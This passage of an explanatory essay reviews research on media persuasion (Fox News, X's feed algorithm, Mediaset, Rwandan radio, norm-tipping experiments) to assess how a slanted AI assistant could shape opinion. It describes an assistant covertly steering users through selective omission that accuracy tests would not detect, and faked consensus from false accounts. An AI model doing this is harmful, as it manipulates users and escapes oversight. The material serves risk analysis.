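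Yale Alumni Magazine's *Changing the channel* reports that people paid to watch CNN were 6 points more likely to believe that other countries had controlled the pandemic better than the US. They were also 6 points less likely to believe that Biden would end police funding and 7 points more likely to support voting by mail. Picot adds that their rating of Trump fell by 3 points. Their choice of candidate and party allegiance did not change. Lempinen reports that their attitudes to policing, climate change and race also stayed largely the same, and that their trust in Biden did not rise as their trust in Trump fell.

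Much of the effect came from what each network chose to report. CNN spent more time on the pandemic and election security, while Fox concentrated on race and protests. Broockman and Kalla call this partisan coverage filtering, in which a network reports facts according to whether they help its side. The treatment group learned more of what CNN reported and came to see the pandemic as more important than the harm done by protests. This is agenda-setting, or influence over which issues people consider important, and it requires no false statements or arguments for a position. An assistant that summarises the news could have the same effect by leaving things out, and a test that checks only the accuracy or stance of its sentences would not detect this.

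About 23 hours of CNN lowered viewers' rating of Trump by 3 points, while a six-minute conversation with an AI shifted presidential support by nearly 4. Per hour, the conversation was far more effective. But CNN wasn't trying to convert these viewers, who were much more committed than an average sample. The researchers also waited three days after the payments for watching CNN ended before surveying them again. The comparison still suggests that changing someone's news sources is an inefficient way to move a particular opinion, even if it changes many beliefs at once.

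Two months later, most participants had gone back to Fox and their opinions had largely returned to where they were. Kalla calls these later data inconclusive about whether the effects were temporary. If 40% of an effect survives each month, a shift of 3 points shrinks to about 0.5 after two months, which an experiment on 763 people could not reliably distinguish from zero. Because most participants were watching Fox again, the experiment also can't separate forgetting from Fox's renewed influence.

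Broockman and Kalla think that Fox constantly "replenishes" its viewers' beliefs, so their original opinions were partly an effect of daily exposure. Those opinions moved when the exposure fell and moved back when it resumed. The decay model behaves the same way after an attitude has levelled off. On this account, a source can have a lasting influence on its regular audience even though no single month of exposure has a lasting effect. The experiment supports this account but does not prove it, because the payments increased CNN viewing as well as reducing Fox viewing.

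### Changing the homepage

People returned to Fox when the payments stopped, but they may keep a change to their news diet that takes no effort. *The consequences of online partisan media* (Guess, Barberá and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 1,037 Americans during the 2018 midterm campaign. According to the University of Illinois, a third of them set their browser's homepage to Fox News for a month, another third set it to the left-leaning HuffPost, and the rest changed nothing. The researchers also encouraged people to change whom they followed on social media, and used records of about 19 million web visits to see what participants read.

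The change in reading lasted at least eight weeks, so a default setting kept people exposed for longer than the experiment required, without anyone persuading them to stay. Guess and his coauthors found little evidence of lasting polarisation in people's attitudes, but they did find a loss of trust in the media (Princeton University, *Consuming online partisan news leads to distrust in the media*, 2021).

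The weak result for attitudes doesn't rule out effects of the size that matters here, because the experiment would probably have missed a shift of 1 or 2 points. With about 346 people in each group and a standard deviation of 25 points, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 5 points. If the correlation between earlier and later answers is as high as 0.8, it has the same chance of detecting a difference of about 3 points.

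Lower trust could affect opinions later even if it doesn't change them at once, because people who distrust the news have a reason to reject reports that might otherwise correct a false belief. Trust also fell in the CNN experiment, where participants became 0.20 standard deviations less convinced that Fox would report a mistake by Trump. That change probably made them better informed about Fox. A general loss of trust is more worrying because it reduces trust in accurate sources as well as slanted ones.

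### Switching a feed's algorithm on and off

Social media feeds resemble a slanted assistant more than television does, because one company's software decides what a huge number of people see. During the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, tested the effect of turning off the ranking algorithm. According to Bocconi University's *Does X's algorithm push politics right*, doing so on Facebook had no measurable effect on users' political attitudes.

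In 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues assigned active American users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). The experiment had nearly 5,000 participants, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026). People who switched from the chronological to the algorithmic feed used X more and moved toward conservative positions, including on the war in Ukraine.

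*The political effects of X’s feed algorithm* reports that users who switched to the algorithm were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to regard the investigations into Trump as unacceptable. These effects are many times larger than those of late campaign contact, though the outcomes differ. The change in priorities is agenda-setting, since a person can start to put crime first without changing their mind about how to reduce it. Users' views of the Trump investigations are judgements about a particular controversy. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* reports no effect on which party people identified with.

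Users who switched from the algorithm to the chronological feed showed no comparable change. The researchers attribute this to the new accounts that the algorithm had led users to follow. Users kept following these accounts after the switch, so the posts still appeared in their chronological feed. If this is right, the effect lasted because people kept seeing posts from these accounts, not because they remembered particular posts for longer. A persuasive conversation can last in this way only if it also changes what the person reads or whom they talk to afterwards.

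This helps to reconcile the studies of X and Facebook. The Meta experiment removed an algorithm that people had already been using, and doing so had no comparable effect on X either. Finding no effect from switching an algorithm off therefore doesn't show that switching it on had no effect. The platforms also used different algorithms in different years, so X's may have had a political slant that Facebook's lacked. The effect of switching the algorithm on applies only to people who were previously using the chronological feed, and they may have chosen it because they differ from most users.

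The results also depend on which outcome is measured. A few weeks may be long enough to change what someone thinks about a current investigation but far too short to change a party allegiance they have held for decades. Researchers who measured only allegiance would have concluded that X's algorithm had no political effect. Measuring only opinions on current issues could lead to the opposite mistake, because a change in those opinions may not affect how anyone votes.

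The results also depend on what replaces the material that researchers remove. A chronological feed shows the most recent posts from followed accounts, which may be just as partisan. Switching to it changes many kinds of content at once, and their effects may offset each other. Piccardi and colleagues (2025) made a narrower change by reranking hostile posts. This, like hiding toxic posts, makes it easier to connect a result to a particular kind of content.

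### When everyone shares the exposure

All the feed experiments that assign individuals to different feeds share a deeper limitation: everyone else's feed stays the same. Someone whose algorithm is off still reads posts by people whose algorithms are on. Friends still bring up stories the algorithm promoted, and journalists and politicians still respond to what is popular. Both the treatment and control groups experience this, so the difference between their averages does not capture these indirect effects.

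The network model with a slanted assistant shows how much an experiment could miss. With an openness to influence of 0.9, the assistant eventually moved the average opinion by 0.83 points. If researchers then disconnected one person from the assistant, that person would still hear everybody else's shifted opinions and would move back by only 0.08 points. The experiment would correctly measure the effect of disconnecting one person, but that is only about a tenth of the assistant's effect on the population. The ratio depends on the model's assumptions, and if people hardly influenced one another, the two figures would be almost equal.

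This problem affects diffuse influence much more than targeted persuasion. A campaign that talks to scattered individuals is roughly like an experiment on them, so the experiment measures the right thing. A slant that reaches everyone also affects people through conversation, news and perceived norms, and experiments on individuals mostly leave those effects out. Null results from such experiments are therefore stronger evidence against targeted persuasion than against diffuse influence. But they don't show that the missing effects are large, and wider discussion could even reduce a slant's effect in a society where people argue back.

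One remedy is to assign whole places instead of individuals, as Coppock, Green and Porter did with precincts. This captures what neighbours pass on to one another, but not the influence of national news, which reaches every precinct. It also leaves fewer units to compare, so the estimates are less precise. The gradual roll-out of television let researchers compare whole regions with and without it, which they could not have arranged themselves.

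Researchers can randomise the timing of an exposure even when the whole country shares it. In an experiment Gary King, Benjamin Schneer and Ariel White reported in 2017, small news outlets published on a chosen topic at a randomly selected time, and national discussion of that topic rose. They compared periods with and without the additional coverage, rather than exposed and unexposed people, so the measured effect includes people who never saw the original articles and joined the discussion because others were talking about it. Because the timing was random, the rise cannot be explained by outlets writing about whatever the public was already discussing.

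The result shows that a source doesn't need a mass audience of its own to affect national discussion. But a rise in discussion can come from both sides of an argument. If outlets published more about accidents involving AI, supporters and opponents of regulation might both speak up more without shifting the balance of opinion. People can also change what they say in public without changing their private attitudes.

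Influencing which topics people think about can still affect what they decide. In Zaller's model, people answer questions using the considerations that come to mind, so a month of stories about accidents would lead someone to give safety more weight relative to cost, even if their view of each had not changed. A minister is also more likely to have to decide whether to suspend a system if the public is already discussing it. An AI assistant that mentions one subject slightly more often than another could influence millions of users, and the people they talk to, in this way.

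## Natural experiments on years of exposure to broadcasters

Experiments that assign individuals to groups miss what people pass on to one another, and few of them last more than a couple of months. Studies of broadcasting can avoid both limits, because some towns received a channel years before their neighbours for reasons unrelated to politics. Researchers can compare whole communities after long exposure, and they have found effects on voting, family size and participation in genocide.

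### How an accident can replace random assignment

Such comparisons can come from a channel's gradual expansion or from differences in signal strength. For example, two towns may be equally far from equally powerful transmitters, but a ridge weakens the signal to one of them. On cable television, a channel's number also affects how much people watch it, because viewers looking for something to watch tend to stop near the channel they just left, which is usually a popular older channel with a low number.

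The comparison is fair only if the accident is unrelated to anything else that was changing opinion. A channel that expands first into towns that are becoming more conservative will seem to have made them so. The accident must also affect people only through the broadcasts, but hills that block a radio signal may also keep out roads and jobs. Researchers can't prove that these conditions hold, but they can look for evidence against them, for example by checking whether a channel appears to have changed votes before it existed. If people in the town without the channel hear about its programmes from neighbours, the comparison understates the total effect.

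### Fox News

Fox News began broadcasting in October 1996, and by November 2000 it was available in about a fifth of American towns with cable. Cable companies signed agreements with it at different times, so often only some neighbouring towns had it. In *The Fox News Effect*, DellaVigna and Kaplan (2007) compared 9,256 towns in 28 states. They estimated that Fox added 0.4 points to the Republican share of the presidential vote between 1996 and 2000 (interval 0.1 to 0.7) when they compared towns within the same congressional district, and 0.7 points (0.4 to 1.0) when they compared towns within the same county. They gave more weight to towns with more voters and adjusted for population and cable system, because Fox had expanded first into large cable systems, which mostly served bigger and more urban towns. Before weighting and adjustment, the Republican share rose by 5.9 points in towns with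 Fox and 7.1 points in towns without it.

The estimated effect of Fox changes sign after adjustment, which is a reason to doubt it. One reason to believe it is that the towns that had Fox by 2000 had not moved toward the Republicans faster than other towns between 1988 and 1996. However, an earlier draft of the paper, which gave small towns the same weight as large ones and included several hundred with unreliable data, found no effect. Martin and Yurukoglu (2017), in *Bias in Cable News*, later found that nearly 40% of the places in the comparison group did have Fox in 2000. With better data, the estimate falls to between 0.26 and 0.36 points. The direction of the effect is therefore more certain than its size.

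Even a small effect could have decided the 2000 presidential election. DellaVigna and Kaplan calculated that Fox News moved about 10,800 votes in Florida, where George W. Bush won by 537. Half that many votes would still be about ten times his margin.

By 2002, most cable subscribers could watch Fox, so later studies needed another source of chance variation in viewing. Martin and Yurukoglu used channel numbers, which cable companies often assigned in the order that channels joined. Moving Fox roughly 15 places closer to the start of the list increased viewing by an average of 2.5 minutes a week, which could mean that one person in 24 watched an extra hour. This extra viewing raised the Republican share of the 2008 presidential vote by 0.3 points, with an interval from almost zero to 0.6. Comparing only places in the same county gave a similar estimate, but the interval included zero.

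Satellite subscribers in the same neighbourhoods provided an unusually good check. They used a national channel list, so Fox's channel number on local cable should not have affected how much Fox they watched, and it didn't. If cable companies had given Fox better numbers where people already liked it, satellite subscribers there would have watched more of it too.

Martin and Yurukoglu then used a model of viewing and voting to estimate that, without Fox on cable, the Republican vote share would have been 0.46 percentage points lower in 2000, 3.59 lower in 2004 and 6.34 lower in 2008. They attribute the growing effect to Fox's larger audience and more conservative slant. In an interview with the American Economic Association, Yurukoglu called the effects in later years "larger than we expected".

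The larger figures assume that the effects of watching last. In the model, viewers move toward the position of the channels they watch and don't move back when they stop. An hour of Fox a week moves a viewer about 5% of the way to its position in one year and about a third of the way in eight. If most of an effect instead fades within a month, as it does after AI conversations, viewers must be persuaded again every week. We can't tell from the votes alone which is happening. The difference matters for policy, because removing a slant would end its influence within months if the effects fade but would hardly reduce it if they last.

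If the effect of exposure levelled off within months, towns that received Fox after 2000 should have caught up by 2004 with those that already had it. DellaVigna and Kaplan found that the gap between early and late towns had not closed by then, and may have grown by 0.2 points. This suggests that an early start has lasting effects, although Fox may simply have kept a larger audience in the early towns.

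### Persuasion rates

An effect on a whole town is hard to compare with an effect on people who opened the door to a canvasser, because most people in the town never watched the channel. Economists therefore calculate a persuasion rate, the share of people reached by a message who change sides because of it, counting only those who were not already on that side. For Fox, DellaVigna and Kaplan divided the change in the vote by the change in the audience and made a small correction for turnout:

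persuasion rate = 1.02 × 0.42 ÷ 12.7 = 3.4%

Here 0.42 is the percentage-point increase in the Republican share, and 12.7 is the percentage-point increase in the share of people who remembered watching Fox in the past week. The estimate from towns in the same county gives a rate of 8.3%. Counting only people who watched for at least half an hour at a stretch as viewers raises the rates to 11.6% and 28.3%. The range is wide because the rate depends heavily on who counts as a viewer.

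By the same measure, canvassing and phone calls persuaded between 4% and 26% of non-voters to vote. So years of access to a news channel did not clearly persuade a larger share of the people it reached than one well-timed visit did. But the visits only had to get people to vote, which is the easier task.

Some of Fox's effect may also have come through turnout. DellaVigna and Kaplan found that turnout rose where Fox arrived, particularly in Democratic districts, which suggests that conservatives who had not voted before began to. They consider this evidence less consistent than the evidence on vote share, and Martin and Yurukoglu could not estimate an effect on turnout precisely. *The Political Impact of Media Bias* separates the share of Democratic voters who switched from the share of non-voters who turned out. Conservatives who start voting can change an election result without changing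 their opinions, so some of Fox's effect may not be persuasion in the sense that questionnaires measure.

Fox's effect seems to reflect more than enthusiasm for one candidate, because the channel also added 0.7 points to the Republican vote share in Senate races, most of which it hardly covered.

### Radio during the Rwandan genocide

The most extreme case is RTLM, a Rwandan radio station that called for the extermination of the Tutsi minority before and during the 1994 genocide. In *Propaganda and Conflict*, Yanagizawa-Drott (2014) used village-level data to estimate how much the station increased the violence. In a 2009 draft, he explains that radio coverage differed between villages because of hills, and that he used prosecutions to measure violence.

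Yanagizawa-Drott attributes about 51,000 perpetrators, or roughly 10% of the overall violence, to the station. The broadcasts affected militia violence more through neighbouring villages than in the villages that could receive them. This is rare evidence that experiments on individuals can miss most of an effect.

Critics have questioned whether radio reception is a good enough measure of listening. A village might have had good reception but few radios, and finding out how many people heard the station would require detailed knowledge of local habits. If hardly anyone did, something else must explain the extra violence in villages with reception, perhaps flatter ground that made them easier for militias to reach. The 10% figure is therefore less certain than it appears.

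The case also provides little evidence about how influence builds up slowly, because the station called openly for violence over a short period. It is unclear whether listeners changed their private attitudes or came to expect that others would join in. A randomised experiment with a Rwandan radio drama addresses this question more directly.

### Channels that only entertained

RTLM's broadcasters wanted to change what people did, but Fox's motives are harder to establish. Martin and Yurukoglu estimate that a more centrist Fox would have had a larger audience. They don't conclude from this that its owners gave up profit to win votes, because a smaller audience can be worth more to advertisers. Better evidence of unintended influence comes from channels that carried hardly any politics.

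*The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV* (Durante, Pinotti and Tesei, 2019) studies Mediaset, Silvio Berlusconi's Italian television network. In 1985 it reached about half the population, mainly through transmitters taken over from local stations. About 90% of its airtime was light entertainment and films, and it had no news programmes until 1991. Before 1992 Berlusconi had no plans to enter politics, and he founded his party, Forza Italia, only three months before the 1994 election.

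Durante and colleagues calculated the strength of Mediaset's 1985 signal in each municipality, and what it would have been without hills. Controlling for the second figure left differences caused by the shape of the land between a town and the transmitter. They also compared towns within the same small area and adjusted for terrain, income and education. Signal strength did not predict how towns voted between 1976 and 1992, but in 1994 a signal one standard deviation stronger added 0.85 percentage points to Forza Italia's vote share. The effect was about the same in towns of fewer than 10,000 people, which nobody would have had much reason to target for political or commercial gain.

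The difference in exposure was small, because almost every town had Mediaset by 1990. Towns that received it before 1985 had about seven years of access by then, compared with four in the others. The effect still lasted for five elections and was 1.0 point in 2008. It disappeared in 2013, but that year the same towns gave 0.5 points more support to the Five Star Movement, a new populist party with a different ideology. Turnout did not differ significantly until 2013, so this effect, unlike the Fox effect, came mainly from how people voted.

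A shift in attitude that fades by 60% in a month could not produce this pattern, so television must have changed something that lasts longer. The results by age suggest what that was. In surveys, the effect was 7.8 points among people who had been under 10 in 1985 and 9.8 points among those who had been 55 or older, with no significant effect among those in between. The youngest and oldest groups also watched the most television.

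People who had early access to Mediaset as children scored lower on literacy and numeracy tests as adults, were less interested in politics, and were less likely to join voluntary associations. Forza Italia was especially popular with less educated and less engaged voters, and its leaders used simpler language than other politicians. Durante and colleagues infer that television made these children more receptive to populism. If they are right, this is strong evidence of unintended influence, because the content had no political message and its owner had no party to promote at the time.

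The explanation for older viewers is different. They became attached to the network through its entertainment and kept watching when it introduced news programmes that strongly favoured Berlusconi. The effect on them is therefore weaker evidence of unintended influence, but it shows how a harmless product can give its owner political power.

*Soap Operas and Fertility* (La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea, 2012) studied television's effect on family size in Brazil, using the different dates at which the network Globo entered local markets. Globo had an effective monopoly on the country's soap operas, and La Ferrara and colleagues note that the families in them were much smaller than real ones. In census data from 1970 to 1991, women in areas with a Globo signal had significantly fewer children. The effect was strongest among poorer women and in the middle and later years of childbearing. The age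 pattern is consistent with women deciding to stop having children earlier.

La Ferrara and colleagues found links between the names parents gave their children and the content of the soap operas. The stories themselves therefore seem to have mattered, which helps to rule out the explanation that television merely left people with less time or brought other changes. The finding is evidence that repeated examples can change behaviour without an argument, whatever the scriptwriters intended. However, a fall in births doesn't show whether women came to want fewer children or to see small families as acceptable to others.

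### Cultivation theory

Long before most of these studies, the communication researcher George Gerbner proposed that television slowly shapes its audience's picture of the world, a process he called cultivation. According to the Museum of Broadcast Communications' *Audience Research*, most earlier researchers had asked whether individual messages or genres changed people, while cultivation researchers studied television as a whole. Gerbner compared heavy and light viewers of similar backgrounds and measured how much more often the heavy viewers gave answers that matched the world shown on television. In an example from A First Look, a website for a communication textbook, heavy viewers believed that 5% of society worked in law enforcement, while light viewers said 1%. Heavy viewers were also more suspicious of other people's motives.

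*Television, Continuity, and Change* (Hermann, Morgan and Shanahan, 2021) combined 3,842 estimates from 406 samples collected over five decades. The average correlation was 0.107, and it varied little between kinds of study. If heavy and light viewers formed two equal groups, a correlation of that size would put them about a fifth of a standard deviation apart, or 5 points on a scale with a standard deviation of 25. That gap is substantial compared with the slants in the worked examples, but the correlation is barely larger than those of up to 0.1 that seem to link almost any two variables in some fields of psychology. Smaller samples also gave larger estimates, which can happen when researchers publish only the studies that find an effect.

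A correlation also can't show that television caused the difference. Someone who fears crime may stay at home and watch more television, and a dangerous neighbourhood could cause both the fear and the viewing. Researchers can adjust for income or age, but not for every reason people watch. *Cultivation Theory and Research* (Potter, 1994) defines the theory's central proposition in terms of how much television people say they watch, which they may remember badly.

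The correlation could also be too small. If light viewers pick up television's picture of the world from heavy viewers, the gap between the two groups will understate television's influence. Poor measurement of viewing also weakens correlations. In Martin and Yurukoglu's data, the simple association between watching Fox and voting Republican was much smaller than the effect they estimated from channel numbers. The cultivation studies are compatible with a meaningful effect of years of viewing, but they are much weaker evidence for it than the roll-outs in Italy and Brazil.

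### Broadcasters and short campaigns

Broadcasters seem to have changed votes where late campaigning hardly did:

| Exposure | Approximate dose | Effect on the vote |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign contact late in a US general election | One contact | 0.13 points among people contacted |
| Fox News on local cable by 2000 | Up to four years | 0.3 to 0.7 points across a town |
| Early access to Mediaset | About three extra years | 0.85 points across a town, per standard deviation of signal |

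The town figures include people who never watched Fox, so the effect on viewers must have been considerably larger. On the lower estimates, Fox won over between one in 30 and one in 12 viewers who were not already voting Republican, compared with about one in 800 voters for late campaign contact. But the interval for campaign contact runs up to 0.55 points, so Fox's effect across whole towns was not clearly larger.

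Much longer exposure explains at least part of the difference. Someone who watched half an hour of Fox a week for two years saw 52 hours of it, about 350 times the length of an average AI conversation in the UK experiments. Each hour of viewing had a very small persuasive effect. The channel had an effect overall because people kept choosing to watch it, whereas few people would keep choosing to read a campaign leaflet.

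DellaVigna and Kaplan found that competition from ten additional cable channels reduced Fox's effect by 0.13 to 0.19 points, either because viewers heard other views or because they watched less Fox. Mediaset and Globo had fewer rivals than Fox. In Italy, the state broadcaster was the only other network with comparable reach.

### Which conditions an AI assistant shares

People return to a widely used assistant because it is useful, so their exposure to it could easily last as long as exposure to a broadcaster. But most requests are about things like recipes, code or emails, while Fox covered politics all day. If a slant affects one answer in a hundred, users get only a hundredth of the exposure that their hours of use would imply. Entertainment television had political effects without political content, apparently because it changed children's skills and habits. An assistant could weaken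 those skills if children use it to avoid practice, or strengthen them if children use it to practice more.

An AI assistant has a clear advantage over a broadcaster in reaching people who disagree with its slant. Martin and Yurukoglu estimate that watching Fox for an extra three minutes a week in 2008 raised the chance of voting Republican by about 1.0 percentage point for a typical Democrat and 0.45 for a typical Republican. But Democrats were less likely to watch, because people prefer news that agrees with them. When Martin and Yurukoglu removed this preference from their simulation, the simulated public moved to the right as a whole instead of polarizing. People who choose an assistant for its coding ability or price are closer to that simulated public, so the same slant could shift average opinion more in an assistant than on a news channel.

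A broadcaster also loses viewers when its bias is visible. Martin and Yurukoglu estimate that Fox could have added about 35 minutes to its average weekly viewing time of 60 minutes in 2008 by moving to the centre. An AI assistant's supplier would not lose users this way if they didn't notice the slant, and most participants in the writing experiments didn't notice it.

Concentrated ownership could increase the effect. In the same model, a single owner of CNN, Fox and the liberal channel MSNBC could have shifted the 2008 vote by up to 29 points by choosing which party to favour, compared with 19 points for the owner of CNN alone. The researchers describe this as a worst case because it assumes an owner who cares only about votes. It also assumes that effects never fade. A few competing companies supply the most widely used AI assistants, but competition provides little protection if they all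 train on similar text and their assistants lean the same way.

Trust can also carry over from one use to another. Older Italians first watched Mediaset for its quiz shows and films, and later watched its news. Someone who has relied on an assistant for years to write letters and plan holidays may likewise ask it how to vote, and a minister may ask it whether to suspend an AI system. The supplier could build that trust without any political aim and acquire one later.

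## Experiments on perceived social norms and apparent consensus

RTLM may have worked partly by changing what listeners expected their neighbours to do. People infer what others think from what they say and do, and often act on that inference even when their own view has not changed. Several experiments have changed perceived norms or public behaviour while private attitudes stayed much the same. These experiments matter for AI because software can now imitate the visible behaviour that people use to infer each other's opinions.

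### Pluralistic ignorance

Pluralistic ignorance occurs when most members of a group privately reject a norm but believe that most of the others accept it. Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller documented it among Princeton University students in 1993. *Exposing Pluralistic Ignorance to Reduce Alcohol Use Among College Students* (Schroeder and Prentice, 1998) recounts that these students rated themselves as less comfortable with drinking on campus than the average student and their own friends. They also overestimated how uniform other people's support was. Students drank in public as if they approved, and took everyone else's drinking as a sign of real approval.

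The error can be large. In an earlier survey that Schroeder and Prentice cite, almost two-thirds of students chose a moderate statement about drinking as their own view. Fewer than 20% chose one of the two more permissive statements, but over 60% thought one of those two described the general attitude on campus. This misperception arose without a campaign to create it. Prentice and Miller also found that male students' private attitudes moved over time toward the norm they had wrongly perceived, so a false impression of what others think may change what people think themselves.

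### A radio drama and two court decisions

*Reducing Intergroup Prejudice and Conflict Using the Media* (Paluck, 2009) tested whether radio could help reconcile Rwandans a decade after the genocide. The programme, *New Dawn*, was a soap opera about two fictional communities that slide into violence and a young couple who organise against it. Paluck matched 12 real communities in pairs and randomly assigned one of each pair to *New Dawn* and the other to a soap opera about health. In each community, 40 adults agreed to meet every month for a year and hear four 20-minute episodes each time. Because the participants listened together, the experiment also captured what neighbours said to one another about the programme.

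*New Dawn* did not change beliefs in the way its writers intended. Its listeners were no more likely than the comparison group to think that mass violence builds up gradually or that bystanders share responsibility for it, and they were less likely to think that people can recover from trauma. But it did change their answers about how people should behave. Someone who would otherwise have had a 50% chance of telling their children to marry within their own group would have had roughly a 40% chance after a year of *New Dawn*. Listeners also agreed more strongly that people should speak up when they disagree.

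At a farewell party, Paluck gave each community a stereo, and researchers noted how the group decided who would look after it. Typically, someone proposed handing it to the local authority. The six comparison communities voiced one dissenting opinion in total, and the six that had listened to *New Dawn* voiced seven.

Paluck suggests that programmes meant to change prejudiced behaviour may do better to target norms than beliefs. The questionnaire supports this less clearly than the stereo result does. The question about what parents tell their children concerns their own conduct, and the question about whether people should keep quiet is partly about personal judgement. Only the question about mistrust in the community was purely about other people, and it showed no significant effect. With twelve communities, standard formulas also tend to understate the uncertainty.

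*The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage* (Tankard and Paluck, 2017) separates the two outcomes better because it measured both people's own opinions and their perceptions of other Americans' opinions. Tankard and Paluck surveyed the same 1,063 people five times between March and late July 2015, before and after the US Supreme Court ruled in June that same-sex couples have a right to marry. Perceived support for same-sex marriage rose after the ruling, but people's own attitudes did not change. The study had no control group because the whole country heard the news, but the rise came immediately after the decision, so a slow trend is an unlikely explanation.

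Attitudes were less stable in an experiment that Tankard and Paluck ran before the ruling. They showed some people a made-up expert opinion that a favourable decision was very likely, and others one that it was very unlikely. Those who expected a favourable decision perceived more support for gay marriage and were more supportive themselves. In *Supreme Court Ruling on Gay Marriage Changed Perception of Norms*, from the Association for Psychological Science, Tankard said that other commitments, such as religious views, hold personal opinions in place. The experiment also compared two opposite forecasts, a sharper contrast than before and after a single ruling.

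In May 2022, seven years after the marriage ruling, someone leaked a draft of the decision that ended the constitutional right to abortion. Paluck's team was already following about 3,000 people, as they explain in Behavioral Scientist's *The Supreme Court Overturned Roe. Will Americans’ Views Toward Abortion Change?* Participants' own opinions stayed the same, but perceived norms moved in the opposite direction from the Court's decision, with participants now thinking that more Americans supported legal abortion. This shift was half the size of the one after the marriage ruling. Protests, angry posts and television coverage of the opposition had followed the leak, so the researchers suspect that people take their cue more from the public reaction than from the ruling itself. If so, perceived norms are easier to manipulate than the marriage study alone would suggest, because posts that look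 like a public reaction are far easier to fake than a Supreme Court ruling.

### Listening alone and listening together

Arias (2019), in *How Does Media Influence Social Norms?*, tested whether it matters that listeners know others are listening too. The setting was San Bartolomé Quialana, a small indigenous community in Mexico. In 2013 its loudspeaker played a 57-minute soap opera about a loving husband who gradually becomes violent. Steep slopes kept the sound from reaching part of the village. There, fieldworkers took the same programme on CD to randomly chosen households and hinted that nobody else was getting it. Within the loudspeaker's reach, they invited randomly chosen households to listen together in a cafeteria. A survey of 340 people over the following days gave these differences from people who were out of reach and received no CD:

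| Outcome | CD at home | Loudspeaker only | Invited to listen together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinks neighbours see violence against women as a serious problem (standard deviations) | −0.14 | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| Says such violence happens often here (standard deviations) | −0.10 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| Would step in or call the police (percentage points) | −4 | 10 | 14 |
| Signed a petition for a support group (percentage points) | −3 | 1 | 16 |
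| Expects the next generation of men to be less violent (standard deviations) | 0.17 | −0.20 | −0.23 |

None of the CD's effects was statistically significant. The script told listeners that the citizens of Quialana believe beating women is wrong, but people who heard it on CD had no sign that their neighbours had heard it too.

The comparison between public and private listening is weaker than the table suggests, because hills determined who could hear the loudspeaker. Households in the two areas were similar on the characteristics Arias could check. Only 59 people were in the CD group, too few to exclude a modest effect. About three-quarters of the households invited to the cafeteria never went, although some of them heard the broadcast from home. Arias also concedes that the broadcast may have changed only what people thought they should tell an interviewer. That would still be a change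 in the perceived norm, but it wouldn't mean that fewer women were beaten. The greater pessimism about the future was unexpected. One explanation is that people who learned that their neighbours saw a serious problem also learned how common the violence was.

If the result holds more widely, some uses of AI would influence people more than others. A chatbot's answer resembles the CD because each user reads it alone, while many accounts agreeing with one another in a public thread are more like the loudspeaker.

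### Saying in public what people already thought

Another experiment shows that private information can work after all if it contains real evidence about other people. For *From Extreme to Mainstream*, Bursztyn, Egorov and Fiorin (2020) recruited 1,600 people from the Pittsburgh area in 2018. They truthfully told some participants that Hillary Clinton had won Pittsburgh's county in the 2016 presidential election, and others that Donald Trump had won the wider metropolitan area. They then offered everyone a cash bonus for authorising a donation to a strongly anti-immigration organisation. Half expected people from their area to see their decision, and half were assured of anonymity.

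Participants who read that Clinton had won were less likely to accept the bonus if they expected others to find out. This gap disappeared among participants who read that Trump had won, because more of those who expected others to find out accepted the bonus, while acceptance stayed the same among those who expected anonymity. Reading that Trump had won also raised participants' estimates of how popular anti-immigrant views were locally. Bursztyn and colleagues conclude that it made people who already held such views more comfortable showing them, without making anyone more xenophobic. An earlier version of the experiment, run in the weeks around the 2016 election, gave consistent results.

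Perceived popularity also softened the reaction of people who probably disagreed. The researchers asked about 1,800 Democrats to divide $2 between themselves and someone who had made the donation. The Democrats gave significantly more if the donation had been public and they had read that Trump won in the donor's area. Social pressure could explain a public donation there, so the donation was weaker evidence of what the donor really thought.

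Participants read the sentence alone on a screen, just as the CD listeners had heard their programme alone, but the sentence changed what participants did in public. The results may differ because an election result is strong evidence of what many neighbours want, whereas a line in a soap opera is only an assertion. Both sentences about Pittsburgh were true. An assistant that regularly mentioned one such fact and left out the other could shift the perceived norm for millions of users.

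### How large a minority needs to be

These studies changed how common a view seemed. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) tested how many people it takes to overturn a convention. They put 194 people into ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the software paired members at random and showed each pair a picture of a face. Both typed a name for it, earning money if the names matched and losing money if they didn't. Participants saw only their own pair's choices and did not know the group's size. Each group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added confederates who always used a different name.

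In the five groups where confederates made up at most 21% of members, an average of only 6% of the other members were using the new name at the end. In the five groups where confederates made up 25% or more, a majority adopted it. Where confederates made up 25% to 27%, uptake was between 72% and 100%. In one pair of groups, a single additional confederate made the difference between failure and success.

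A simple model explains why the change is so abrupt. It assumes that people remember their last 12 encounters and use whichever name they met most often. If a quarter of the group always uses the new name and nobody else does yet, a given person will have met it in most of their last 12 encounters only about 1.4% of the time. But each person who switches makes the new name slightly more common. If the share who always use the new name is above a threshold, which the model puts at 24.3% for large populations, each round of switching leads to a larger one. Below that threshold, people who switch go back to the old name before enough others join them, as happened in the groups that failed.

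The 25% figure is weak evidence about politics. Participants in the experiment did not care which name won and were paid only for matching. A person who opposes the death penalty, by contrast, loses something by adopting the other side's view and may have friends who also oppose it. Centola and colleagues say that 25% is not a universal value and cite other estimates from 10% to 40%. They extended the model to people biased toward the established convention and found that changing it took only a marginally larger minority. But that bias is a habit, much weaker than a moral or religious conviction. The experiment is better evidence about conventions people follow mainly to match others, such as which words are acceptable in a forum or how rude a reply can be.

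Historical cases can't easily fill this gap. In *Social tipping points and forecasting norm change*, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler point out that researchers can't tell from data on past sudden changes which models can predict the next one, so they too ran a large laboratory experiment.

People respond to how common a view is among what they encounter, so small communities are much easier to tip than countries. Adding ten false members to a forum with 30 active members would bring the false share to 25%, while reaching that share on a platform with 10 million active members would take more than 3 million.

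### AI swarms and synthetic consensus

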